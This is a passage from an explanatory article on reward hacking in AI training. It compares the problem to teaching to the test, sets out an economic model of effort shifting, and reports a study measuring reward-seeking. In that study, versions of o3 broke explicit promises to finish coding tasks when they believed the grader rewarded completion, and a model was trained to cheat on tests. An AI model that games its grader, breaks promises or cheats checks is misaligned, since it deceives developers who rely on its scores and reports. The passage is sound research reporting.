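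The researchers recommend testing a correction with best-of-N sampling or a short training run, on at least two starting models of different lineages. This is affordable for a laboratory and fits Malik and colleagues' finding that a reward model's usefulness depends on its relation to the policy. However, short runs cannot rule out problems that appear only after long training, when responses that were once very rare can start to matter.

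### Teaching to the test

Schools face a related problem. A teacher whose class will soon take an important exam may drill the kinds of questions it contains. Some of the gain in scores comes from real learning and some from tricks that work only on that exam. Subjects not on the exam get less time.

Economists have a theory of this. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that people with several tasks shift their effort towards those that an employer can measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory to AI training. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, but the evaluation covers only some of them. Suppose there are two equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and that only the first one is measured. If the agent gives the measured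 quality twice the weight of the other, the results are:

| | Effort on measured quality | Measured quality | Unmeasured quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal division | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Agent's division | 80% | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

The measured quality improves by about a quarter, but the total falls by 5%. Construct underrepresentation causes this loss, because the agent neglects what the measure leaves out. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is inevitable under any finite evaluation. But their proof compares the agent with an ideal division of effort, so a trained policy could fall short of the ideal and still be better than the untrained model in every respect. It is also unclear what "effort" means for a language model, which may be able to improve its tone and its accuracy at once.

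Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI agents use more tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 tools form 4,950. If a developer's evaluation budget grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the share of interactions the developer can check will shrink towards zero. This assumes that a constant share of the pairs needs separate checks, but good general measures might make those checks unnecessary.

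The comparison with schools has limits. An examination board can keep its questions secret and write new ones every year, whereas a policy receives constant feedback from the reward model throughout training. Examinations also sample skills that pupils will use elsewhere. In RLHF, the scored responses are much like the ones users will receive, so padding that earns reward is itself a defect in the product. This makes the damage easier to find, because a developer can read the trained policy's answers immediately, while a school may wait years to learn whether its pupils can use what they were taught.

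Pupils know that they are taking an examination, but a policy can become long-winded because long answers scored well, without representing rewards or graders at all. Whether some policies do represent them is a separate question.

### The aim that a policy learns

Even if a reward measured honesty perfectly, including on the policy's own responses, the policy could still learn a different aim that earns the same reward in training. In a well-known video game example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right. The reward was a valid measure of collecting coins, but both aims earned the same reward as long as running to the right led to the coin.

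For language models, one such aim is to do whatever the grader, an automated process that scores the model's outputs, rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the developer's intentions, so the researchers created a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developer wants.

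The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty. For the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders value finishing the task. The documents described only what the grader rewards and the leaders value, never how AI models behave, so that the copies could not imitate an example. The researchers then gave each copy coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

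They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points in the earlier version and 78 in the late one. In both conditions, the leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, and the late version usually sided with the grader. This choice was often explicit in its written reasoning.

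The test had to give the grader and another party conflicting preferences. When the researchers changed only one party's preference at a time in preliminary tests, models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing, so a change in behaviour could not show whom a model was trying to please. To check the improved method, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please company leaders. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified each version's target.

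The researchers found similar results beyond the broken promises, across 14 coding evaluations that also tested harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the o3 versions increasingly followed the grader, but their choices showed little or no trend in conflicts that did not involve it. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

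The percentages for broken promises don't show how often the model would break promises in ordinary use. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the earlier version well below its usual level, probably because they drew attention to honesty, so the gap between conditions is more informative than either figure alone. The released o3 also had safety training that these versions lacked. The documents described an automated code grader. The researchers' definition of a grader also includes reward models trained on preference labels, but Højmark and colleagues caution that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another.

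A better reward model might not have prevented this. When the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promise 91% of the time. A developer who saw only that condition would have seen a sound measure give a high score to an apparently honest model, with no sign that the model's honesty depended on its prediction of what the grader would reward.
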